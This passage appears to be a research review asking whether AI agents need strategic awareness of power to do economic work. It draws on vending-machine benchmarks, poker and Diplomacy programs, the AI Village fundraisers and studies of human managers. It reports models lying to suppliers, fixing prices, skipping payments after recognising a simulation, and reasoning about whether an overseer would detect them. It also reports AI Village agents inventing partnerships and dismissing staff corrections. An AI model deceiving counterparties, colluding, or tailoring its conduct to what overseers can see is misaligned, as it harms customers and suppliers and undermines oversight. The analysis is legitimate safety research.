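GPT-5.5 earned about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each ran its business alone, but it earned more when the two competed in the Arena, without the lies and withheld refunds that Andon Labs had seen from Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 may have done better there because low shelf prices matter more in the Arena than hard bargaining with suppliers, though Andon Labs has not tested this.

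Andon Labs' statements about GPT-5.5 and price-fixing seem to conflict. In June, the company wrote that GPT-5.5 never accepts an invitation to fix prices. Less than two weeks earlier, Andon Labs had quoted Opus 4.8's note that it had "confirmed the collusion with both parties". Opus 4.8's opponents in the Arena results published the same day as that quote were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so if the note comes from one of those games, GPT-5.5 was one of the parties.

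Both statements can be true, because the June one describes five games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The earlier note records only how Opus 4.8 interpreted the replies it got, and it may come from a game with other opponents. In September, Andon Labs gave earlier GPT models as its example of scoring well without misconduct, but its evidence for GPT-5.5 was that the model cited real prices, which is about honesty towards suppliers. The evidence therefore supports saying that GPT-5.5 was honest with suppliers and stayed out of cartels in the June games, but not that it has never joined one.

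The work does not require misconduct. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest single-player balance in the table. But good conduct does not show that a model lacks strategic awareness. A buyer who truthfully tells one supplier about another's lower price is using leverage just as much as a buyer who invents the price. An agent that stays out of a cartel may have failed to see the profit in it, or seen the profit and turned it down.

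GPT-5.5's results don't distinguish these possibilities, but Opus 5.5's reasoning does, because the model considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time. Like Carlsmith's honest employee, it had in mind both the option and what it would bring. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels can't explain why it also earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player game, which has no competitors to collude with.

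### Poor judgement or poor memory?

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but the details suggest that it earned less because of poor business decisions, not because it behaved better. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times a run, and kept charging well above its competitors' prices for Coke after sales had stopped.

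Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 paid fraudsters and overpaid honest suppliers because it lost information from memory. When the visible text reaches its limit, the system compacts it and details get lost. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and went through more than twice as many compactions. An agent that has forgotten a supplier's last price, or that the supplier cheated it, will bargain badly however well it understands suppliers. If the mistakes came instead from a failure to model other people, the comparison between the two models would support the claim that planning a business well requires a model of how others will respond.

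Andon Labs tested this by running Opus 4.8 at a lower reasoning setting, and it did much better, so memory probably explains a good part of the loss. Memory can't easily explain all of it, because at the lower setting Opus 4.8 used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at its maximum and still earned less. Fable 5 also stayed well below Opus 4.7 whatever its reasoning setting. Petersson's earlier study found no clear link between when a model broke down and when its memory filled up, although those models were much weaker and the game was simpler.

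The rest of the gap may come from Opus 4.8's weak robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic lists this weakness in the model's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, as an Andon Labs co-founder noted in a post collected by Backlist. Unlike Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 did not lie to suppliers, which could also explain some of the difference in purchase prices, but not the payments to fraudsters.

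Opus 4.8 probably forgot too much and was too easy to fool. Neither weakness has much to do with a broad understanding of power. A rule such as never sending a new supplier more than $200 before the first delivery arrives could have prevented much of the fraud. An accurate view of which suppliers are honest is a task-scoped world model, and nobody has shown that an AI needs more than that to earn what Opus 4.7 earned. The most helpful comparison would be with a simple program that has fixed rules for stock, prices and suppliers, but Andon Labs publishes no score for one.

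### Models that know they are in a test

Vending-Bench gives the model the role of Charles Paxton, an agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. Several models have recognized that the scenario is simulated. Opus 4.8 often knew this, and Fable 5 used it to excuse its own conduct. In one case Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run proposed a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

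The knowledge seems to have hurt the performance of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model remembered the benchmark's paper, including that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a set-up, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the game does include dishonest suppliers and planned failures. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

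This is the clearest sign in Vending-Bench that a system's model of its situation can be wider than its job. Nothing in the vending business required Fable 5.2 to know that it was an AI under evaluation. It knew because it had learned from a great deal of text, and it applied that knowledge to its own case without being asked. That supports Carlsmith's argument that general training produces broad awareness whether or not the task needs it. It does not support the argument that awareness comes because it is useful, as the awareness here went along with a poor result. (Small orders and weak bargaining could have other causes, so the link is only suggestive.)

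The models also reason about who might punish them, which is closer to Carlsmith's concern than haggling with suppliers. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It noted that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices and went ahead. Another time it declined because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it would do, which would mean the model was planning around what an overseer can see.

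A model in Vending-Bench can avoid a report to the management, but it can't copy itself, prevent its own replacement or make the management depend on it. So the benchmark can show that a model predicts an overseer's reactions, but not whether it represents leverage it might have over the overseer.

The instruction to do whatever it takes matters more for judging the models' characters than for judging their strategic awareness. A model that reads it literally may think its employer has approved of lying, but the lie still shows that the model can work out what a supplier will believe. Because of the instruction, the results don't show how often a model would plan this way for an ordinary employer who also cares about the law and the firm's reputation. The instruction can't be the whole explanation for the other models' behaviour, since GPT-6 Astra played the same game without lying.

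### A real shop and real money

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee. Anthropic ran a similar experiment, Project Vend, as a follow-up to the simulation. An agent called Luna runs an entire physical shop, Andon Market, according to The Indie Feed. The shop's customers and suppliers are real, so an agent that dismissed them as part of a test would be wrong, and a supplier it cheated could stop dealing with it or tell others. This gives the shop's manager more reason to think about reputation than a game that ends after a year. But there is no similar shop with a simpler manager to compare it with, so we can't tell from its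 profits how much Luna's understanding of other people contributes.

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a larger trial with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages to possible customers. All 15 businesses lost money, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, mostly because it spent so little, and it made no sales. An agent that spent nothing would have done better than all three models, though three days is too short to judge a business.

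## Poker, Diplomacy and cooperative games

Vending-Bench combines rival sellers, suppliers to win over and a year of unexpected events, so it can't show which of these creates the need to model other people's reactions. Games make it easier to separate these factors. In poker, players compete under fixed rules. Diplomacy players also need allies, and in cooperative games all players want the same result. The AI Village, where agents work together on real tasks such as raising money for charity, combines a shared goal with an open world.

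### Poker without profiles

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built it by having a program play against copies of itself, at random to begin with. After each practice hand, the program works out how much better or worse it would have done with each action it didn't take. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and chooses actions with high regret more often. If calling has a regret of 30, raising has 10 and folding has none, the standard rule is to call 75 percent of the time and raise 25 percent. After eight days on a single server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, the program had a strategy for the whole game.

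Pluribus's original strategy is coarse because it considers only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. So after the first round of betting, Pluribus searches for a better strategy for its current situation. The search allows for each player to follow the original strategy or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works only against opponents who never adjust will score poorly in this search.

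Pluribus also has to bluff. Suppose there is $100 in the pot on the last round and Pluribus bets another $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, the opponent gains nothing on average by calling, because

(1/3 × $200) − (2/3 × $100) = 0.

An opponent should always fold to a player who bluffs too rarely and always call one who bluffs too often. To keep its bluffing balanced, the poker AI Pluribus calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding before it plays the hand it has. Its calculations therefore cover what a bet reveals to the other players and how they might respond.

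Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus, five at a time. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80 with a $100 big blind (a compulsory opening bet), with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the results, both of which were significant at the 5 percent level.

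The professionals knew each opponent by a fixed alias, so they could study that opponent's habits. Pluribus doesn't do this or adapt its strategy to individual opponents, partly because known methods of exploiting a player's weaknesses need too many hands to be worthwhile. This is good evidence that a system can excel at a competitive game of hidden information and bluffing without profiling its opponents. Like AlphaGo, Pluribus also doesn't need a model of the outside world. It can pressure an opponent with a large bet without representing who owns the computer it runs on or what the winnings could buy.

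This is possible in poker because the rules list every legal move and copies of the program can play as many practice hands as they need. A program running a shop has no complete list of possible moves and can't practise as much as it needs.

### Cicero and the value of a promise

Poker also gives players few chances to cooperate, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this is one reason self-play succeeded there. In Diplomacy, cooperation is essential. Seven players, each controlling a European power, try to capture a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Before each turn they talk privately in pairs, and then everyone's orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so players often bargain over support, but nobody has to keep a promise.

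Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022, first estimates what a human in each position would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It learned these habits from a collection of more than 125,000 human games. But players may also depart from habit when it pays, so Cicero adjusts each estimate. The probability of a move is proportional to

*h* × e^(*v*/λ),

where *h* is the probability of the move according to human habit, *v* is its value to the player and λ (lambda) sets how closely players stick to habit. Suppose a neighbour has just agreed to a truce, and habit suggests an 80 percent chance of retreat and a 20 percent chance of attack. If attacking is worth one point more to the neighbour, the predicted chance of attack is 40 percent when λ is 1 and 65 percent when λ is 0.5. The value of each move depends on what the others do, so Cicero repeats the calculation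 many times.

Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said. For the player it is talking to, it selects the plausible move that would help Cicero most. A language model writes a message to match both sets of moves. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects by revealing too much.

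In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance of an attack and stays to defend. If England agrees only on condition that France leave two valuable territories, Cicero keeps its armies where they are because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

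Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know during the games that it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It finished in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament. Negotiations lasted five minutes, and this fast pace may have hidden some of its mistakes.

Cicero planned how to use its leverage, at least within the game. It predicted what other players stood to gain, how they would act after receiving its messages, and what they could do with information it gave away. But when choosing messages, it considered only the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player later. It reached a human level without tracking trust over many turns, which might seem necessary for playing Diplomacy well.

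It is unclear how much of that success came from negotiation. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games, though its messages were often incoherent and didn't match its plans. If it won mostly by moving its units better, its results are weaker evidence about what bargaining requires.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

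Cicero needed specialised training, but ordinary language models can now play the full game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 came first. The publication Every, which launched an earlier version of the project, reported that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Claude often chose peace over victory.

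Exchanging messages did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, o3 beat Moonshot's Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages the gap was only 0.65 points and no longer statistically significant. o3 kept unusually good relations with the other powers, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often models broke their promises. The average ranged from 35 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi K2. All four models they tested broke promises to attack or to support another player's units much more often than promises of neutrality or defence, which the researchers take as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom. Mistakes could also explain the difference. The models often got orders wrong, especially support orders, and the method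 counted a failure to act as a broken promise, even when a model had tried to keep its word but written an invalid order.

Models can also do well at Diplomacy without conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for the version of the game without messages. The model won 22.3 percent of its games against a pool of other programs that included Cicero with its search turned off. An even share among seven players would be 14.3 percent.

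Human Diplomacy players who negotiate more tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that all eight tactics they studied, from discussing moves to apologising, correlated with gains in territory. The strongest correlation was only 0.24, though, and a player who is already doing well may have more to talk about.

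In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the value of negotiation more directly. They designed a four-player game based on Risk, with a simple map so that tactical skill would matter less. Each player has to conquer two secretly assigned regions, can see only nearby territory and may make private, non-binding agreements. A mixed group of language models won 22.2 percent of games when they could negotiate freely, 16.7 percent when told to deal with only one opponent, and 12.3 percent when they couldn't negotiate at all.

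This shows that influence over other players helped a lot in the game. It doesn't show how much it helped players to represent that influence, because the experiment removed their options without changing their knowledge. The other interventions come closer to testing this. When O'Neill and colleagues told the models to bargain more aggressively, or to seek more support from opponents, the win rate rose to 30.9 percent. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. The models apparently had leverage that they didn't use until prompted, much as the negotiating agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition benefited from instructions about walking away.

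The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent of games from the positions that human participants had played, while the humans won 41.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31 percent of its negotiations, but it kept 78 percent of its agreements, compared with 65 percent for the humans.

### Partners instead of rivals

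Players also have to predict each other in cooperative games, where everyone wants the same outcome. In Hanabi, a card game for two to five people, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints such as "these two cards are blue". A good player therefore considers why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment, and what the partner will conclude from the player's response.

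Programs that train only with copies of themselves become very good at Hanabi, but they rely on conventions that other players may not share. Two copies may settle on the rule that a hint about blue means "play your newest card", which a new partner would misread as "these are blue". In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reported, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, that agents trained with one method averaged about 24 points with their training partners but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Randomly relabelling the colours during training, which stops agents from giving a particular colour an arbitrary meaning, raised the second average to about 15.

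In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues built a simple two-player version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a cramped kitchen. Players carry onions to a pot, plate the soup and serve it for a shared score. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players did better with people, because they had learned to account for human habits, including mistakes.

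In two-player poker, a stranger who plays badly against a sound strategy loses money to the other player. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a stranger who blocks the route to the stove hurts both players. Training against copies of itself can therefore give an agent a safe strategy against rivals but leave it badly prepared for partners. Bakhtin and colleagues found both results in Diplomacy. An algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly against several humans, even in games without talking, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

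A program can sometimes break human conventions without hurting its play. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages, once moved into an Austrian home centre early in a game, which players often take as an act of war. It also built up a navy as Germany, usually a land power, and still impressed experienced players.

In Hanabi and Overcooked, players have to model what their partners believe and intend. A hint is leverage in a weak sense, because it changes what a partner does, but the players have nothing to bargain over. If one cook threatens to stop chopping onions unless the other does the dishes, carrying out the threat loses both of them the same points. Nash's formula has no division of gains to predict, because neither player can gain while the other loses.

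### A fundraiser with no opponent

Raising money for charity also looks like a cooperative task, but a fundraiser has no fixed list of moves. AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a shared group chat, and the group gets a new goal every few weeks. The first was to choose a charity and raise as much as possible for it. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,984 for two charities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, setting up a donation page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release.

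The agents needed things that other people controlled, even though nobody was trying to stop them. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot before the model had gained enough standing to post in the forums it was trying to use. Claude models refused to tick a box stating that they were not robots. Human visitors to the group chat gave advice but also distracted the agents with requests for games and travel plans.

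The agents knew little about their own situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an email to thank its donors, then made up an address. It took the agents about five weeks to realise that each had its own computer. So a group of agents could raise almost $2,000 with a poor understanding of their own situation, at least when they had an interested audience.

A year later, much more capable agents raised only $510, for Doctors Without Borders. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to people being less excited to watch, since viewers had given most of the money the first time. Humans could no longer join the chat, and AI agents had become less of a novelty. The agents also spent most of their effort promoting the campaign to other AIs. One of them, Claude Opus, posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents, whose readers presumably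 included few donors.

Permission mattered too. The staff had tightened the rules for the second fundraiser, and agents had to get approval before contacting strangers. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails during projects in late 2025. Most of the addresses didn't exist, and most of the messages contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a machine-written summary with a warning that it may contain errors, reports that approvals were slow and that GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a human supporter told it that it could.

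An agent that wanted to raise more money under these conditions would have had to predict what the staff would approve, so modeling its overseers was part of the task. This supports the claim that developers can't easily build a useful system that doesn't model its overseers. But predicting whether someone will approve an email is much easier than predicting what would follow from evading or disabling them.

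The two fundraisers are a poor test of whether understanding influence helps, because the audience, the rules and the models all changed between them. They do show that general capability did not make up for a lost audience. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the agents worried about whether people would trust a campaign run by AI. They responded by spending too much effort on receipts and verification, and less on reaching donors.

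### Rivals, allies and invented credibility

Other Village projects were openly competitive. When the agents competed to sell merchandise, Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126. In its timeline, AI Digest attributes this lead to a large number of promotional articles. The agents were again competing for attention, but they did not form a price cartel. A later goal, cleaning up a park, depended on recruiting allies. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 volunteer sign-ups, including a woman who went on to organise her own group.

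The agents sometimes strengthened their position by inventing support. They built a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. According to Kozobarich, they later told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

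Like the bakery's invented quote, the Heifer claim makes the sender look harder to turn down, but it may not have been a bluff. The agents' memories are repeated summaries, which tend to lose doubts. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Opus 5.5's false price list in Vending-Bench followed from a calculation, but the Heifer claim could have grown without anyone planning it, because a system can mislead people to its advantage without representing that advantage.

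AI Digest also added a conflict to a cooperative task. Agents building a game together each secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and anyone who rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. Before this, the agents had only needed to understand each other's work, but now they also had to consider what the others might be hiding. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that only two models managed to deceive the others, and both needed a second attempt. Suspicion did more damage than the sabotage. DeepSeek's model decided that irregular spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

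They also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure, and kept to their decision after a member of staff explained what had happened. In another case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and took the staff's correction for gaslighting. One agent later wrote in the Village's history that the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The agents had mistaken their own records for proof. They weren't trying to gain anything, so this doesn't look like resistance to overseers.

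### Where the demand comes from

Poker and Hanabi are both closed games with hidden cards, and they differ most clearly in whether the players' interests conflict. Both require players to model what others know, but only poker rewards threats and bluffs. Although the fundraisers shared a goal, as Hanabi players do, influence was valuable to them because people outside the team controlled the money, accounts and permissions. Competition is therefore enough to make leverage matter, but an open task can also do so without an opponent. Only the fundraisers had to deal with overseers as part of the work, and this evidence comes from a single project with no controlled comparison.

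| Example | Conflict of interest | Actors | World | What a player needs to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker (Pluribus) | Full | 6 | Closed | How opponents may respond to a bet |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | Mixed, with temporary alliances | 7 | Closed board, free conversation | What others gain and whether they will keep their word |
| Hanabi | None | 2 to 5 | Closed | What partners know and will infer from a hint |
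| Overcooked (research version) | None | 2 | Closed | What the partner will do next |
| AI Village fundraisers | None over the goal, but competition for attention | 4 agents at first, plus donors, websites and staff | Open | What donors will trust and what websites and staff will allow |

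## What human occupations show

Much of the intuition behind Carlsmith's argument comes from watching people work. A company head knows which directors could remove her and what would keep their support. A laboratory head knows who decides on grants, and a campaign manager knows what a union will want in return for its endorsement. It seems natural to infer that an AI system doing the same work equally well would have to know the same things.

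But people also use what they know about power to get a job, keep it and get promoted. An AI system that a company installs as its sales manager doesn't have to compete for the job. So the inference holds only if understanding power helps people do the work itself, not just advance their careers.

### Promotion and performance

Fred Luthans, Richard Hodgetts and Stuart Rosenkrantz tried to separate the two in *Real Managers* (1988). Trained observers recorded what 248 managers were doing at random moments over two weeks. The researchers sorted the activities into four groups, one of which was networking, which covered socialising, office politics and dealing with outsiders. They called managers successful if they had risen quickly for their years of service, and effective if their subordinates said that the unit did good work and reported being satisfied and committed themselves.

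| Activity | Share of all managers' activity | Relative weight in fast promotion | Relative weight in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 19% | 48% | 11% |
| Routine communication | 29% | 28% | 44% |
| Managing staff | 20% | 11% | 26% |
| Planning and control | 32% | 13% | 19% |

Fewer than one manager in ten was in the top third for both success and effectiveness. If these figures are right, an AI system could copy what effective managers do and spend little time on networking, the activity that most obviously requires a model of one's own influence. It would still have to understand people, because settling a conflict or motivating a tired team depends on how people react. The measure of effectiveness is open to doubt, though, because a manager who networks well may bring in money and allies that subordinates never notice.

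In an experiment reported in *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) measured managers' contributions more directly by assigning managers to teams at random and controlling for everyone's individual skill. People who chose to be managers did worse in the role than people randomly given it. In an earlier version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) attributed this partly to overconfidence, especially about social skills. Economic decision-making skill, roughly the ability to allocate limited resources well, best predicted good management.

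So people can manage a team well without having sought the position. But the experiment gives managers their authority, and they don't have to outmanoeuvre a rival department or fight for a budget. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether understanding influence would have helped with those tasks.

Weidmann and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that the gap Luthans reported between promotion and performance may be smaller than it looks. They checked participants' careers on LinkedIn, and those who managed well in the laboratory were substantially more likely to win promotions. They then measured the same skills in store managers at a large retailer, where an increase of one standard deviation in manager quality went with $4.1 million (25 percent) more in annual sales per store.

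The psychologist David McClelland thought good managers need a taste for power. In *Power is the great motivator*, a reprint of a 1976 article, McClelland (2003) argues that a strong need to achieve doesn't make someone a good manager, because people with that need want to do things themselves and get quick, concrete feedback. In 1982 McClelland and Richard Boyatzis published a test of this idea on 237 managers at the telephone company AT&T. When the managers joined, they wrote stories about pictures, and the researchers scored the stories for motives. Managers with a fairly strong need for power, a weak need for affection and a lot of self-restraint had typically reached higher levels than the others 8 and 16 years later.

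The result held only for nontechnical managers. Among managers with engineering responsibilities, no motive predicted success. Both findings concern promotion and the desire for power. A manager may want power without understanding how to get it.

### Political skill

Organisational psychologists measure something closer to strategic awareness, which they call political skill. They define it as "the ability to effectively understand others at work" and to use that knowledge to influence them. The definition applies only within an organisation. The usual measure is an 18-item questionnaire.

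Munyon, Summers and colleagues (2014), in *Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, pooled studies that compared people's political skill scores with how they did at work. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018), in *Political Skill*, report the main correlations as 0.26 with task performance (the core duties of a job) and 0.38 with contextual performance (such as helping colleagues). With correlations of this size, one would expect an employee with more political skill than 84 percent of colleagues to be at about the 60th percentile for task performance and the 65th for contextual performance. Political skill still predicted task performance after Munyon and colleagues controlled for personality and general mental ability.

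These averages cover very different settings. The likely range for task performance was −0.07 to 0.52, so political skill may not help in some jobs.

Among the components of political skill, Munyon and colleagues found that networking ability, interpersonal influence and apparent sincerity predicted task performance, but social astuteness, which covers reading people and situations, did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that good work requires a good model of other people, because they ran this analysis after the main one, and it is hard to see how someone could influence colleagues well while misreading them. People may also judge their own astuteness badly. According to QIC-WD's *Political Skill*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, one item is about whether people "instinctively know the right things to say or do" to influence others. Someone could honestly agree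 without being able to explain how they know.

A bigger problem is that much of this research measures performance by supervisors' ratings, and a politically skilled employee may simply be good at handling the supervisor. Blickle and colleagues describe a study in which supervisors were less likely to see flattery as manipulative when it came from a politically skilled subordinate. Supervisors also rated subordinates as more helpful when they noticed less flattery from them. Munyon and colleagues found that reputation accounts for part of the link between political skill and task performance.

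Blickle and colleagues report that car salespeople who were both outgoing and politically skilled sold more cars than those with any other combination of the two traits. Sales figures don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, so political skill can improve the work itself, at least when the work is persuading customers to buy.

*Career success implications of political skill*, a survey of 191 employees in a wide range of occupations, found that networking ability was the component of political skill most strongly linked to career outcomes. Networking was also the strongest component for Luthans.

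### Contact with people and influence over them

Political skill matters more in some jobs than in others, and the amount of contact with people doesn't fully explain the difference. In *Job demands as a moderator of the political skill-job performance relationship*, Blickle, Kramer and colleagues (2009) used a standard classification of jobs by the demands they make. Political skill predicted performance better in jobs with high enterprising demands, which include leading, negotiating and persuading. Social demands, which include teaching and caring for people, made no significant difference. Nurses deal with people all day, but most of their work isn't getting people to agree to something.

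*Political Skill and Manager Performance* (Gansen-Ammann, Meurs and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among managers rated by their subordinates. In management jobs with many enterprising demands, each extra step in political skill brought a larger gain in performance than the one before. In jobs with fewer such demands, the gains levelled off once a manager had reached average political skill. The evidence for differences between jobs is limited, and QIC-WD notes that most studies could not test for them thoroughly.

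People also need to understand each other to cooperate. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while maths-heavy but less social jobs shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs requiring high levels of both mathematical and social skills.

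Deming explains this with a model in which workers trade tasks. Suppose Ana and Ben each have to produce a forecast and a slide deck. Ana needs 2 hours for a forecast and 6 for a deck, and Ben needs the reverse. Working alone, each spends 8 hours. If Ana makes both forecasts and Ben both decks, each spends 4 hours, plus the time to explain what they want and sort out misunderstandings. If that takes an hour each, both save 3 hours. If it takes 4 hours each, they gain nothing. In Deming's model, social skill reduces this extra time.

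Ana and Ben each need to know what the other wants and will misunderstand, much like partners in Hanabi, but neither has to threaten or outbid the other. So the growing demand for social skills does not in itself mean more demand for people who understand power. The Journalist's Resource quotes Deming's explanation for the trend, that computers are "still very poor at simulating human interaction". That was reasonable at the time, but it is out of date now that AI agents can negotiate and play Diplomacy.

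### The couch potato

Garfinkel's couch potato understands money and influence but mostly doesn't pursue them. This is a counterexample to the view that people learn about power mainly because their work requires it, which implies that people with undemanding jobs would know little about it.

In Open Philanthropy's review, Garfinkel used the example of a couch potato to make a point about motives. He thought that talk of an AI system's "objectives" makes designing a harmless planner sound like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object without moving it very far. If one rocket is slightly out of place, the object flies off. Human couch potatoes don't seem to stay on the sofa because of such a delicate balance, or because they are stupid, care only about the next few minutes or can't consider ambitious actions.

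Carlsmith replied that the couch potato does have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding taxes and the gym. He worried that even these could become dangerous in a system with far more than human ability. But he conceded that people who are excellent at science or engineering can resemble the couch potato in many ways, so it was not that hard to imagine improving their scientific ability "without doing much to their power-seeking".

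A brilliant chemist knows what a department head can do but may never use that knowledge to plan an experiment. Her skill at chemistry doesn't show that chemistry requires an understanding of power, because she would understand power even if she had become a gardener.

### Nobody to compare with

Every competent adult grew up among parents, teachers and other children, and learned from them who can reward or punish whom. All chief executives have this knowledge, so nobody can check how well someone without it would run a company.

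Garfinkel's review suggests that the explanation goes back further than childhood. Human evolution often rewarded control over others. Garfinkel wrote that, on high estimates of past violence, the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Given that history, it would be strange if people didn't seek power, whatever their work requires. Garfinkel was discussing why humans pursue power, but the same history would also explain why they understand it. AI developers, by contrast, would almost never reward a system for killing someone, and they might regularly reward it for letting a person switch it off.

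The missing comparison group also limits what a sceptic can conclude from the research on political skill. If lawyers who read very well won only slightly more cases than lawyers who read well, that wouldn't show that an illiterate lawyer could do the job. Similarly, a correlation of 0.26 among people who all have a basic grasp of power is little evidence of how a worker without that grasp would do.

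### Human methods and machine methods

Even if people could not do a job without understanding power, a machine might do it without that understanding. Carlsmith distrusted inferences from human methods, noting that the pressures that shape AI systems may be very different from those that shaped human evolution.

Chess is the standard example of a skill that machines acquired without the broader abilities people expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do little else. Poker is more relevant to strategic awareness because professionals study their opponents' habits, and the program Pluribus beat them without doing so.

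Such inferences don't always fail. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not translate well without knowing about the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", for example, it has to know that a box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. The programs that now translate such sentences easily are mostly large language models, which do know a great deal about the world. Nobody has shown that they need all of that knowledge to translate, but Bar-Hillel's inference has held up better than Hofstadter's.

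Chess and poker also have rules that let a program practise millions of times. Most of the jobs that Carlsmith's argument is about can't be practised that much, so a machine has less opportunity to find its own way of doing them.

### Six occupations

The human evidence is most useful for sorting jobs by how much success depends on other people's choices. The ordering below is a judgement, because none of these studies ranks all six jobs.

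| Occupation | Whose choices affect the result | What the worker must predict about reactions to herself |
|---|---|---|
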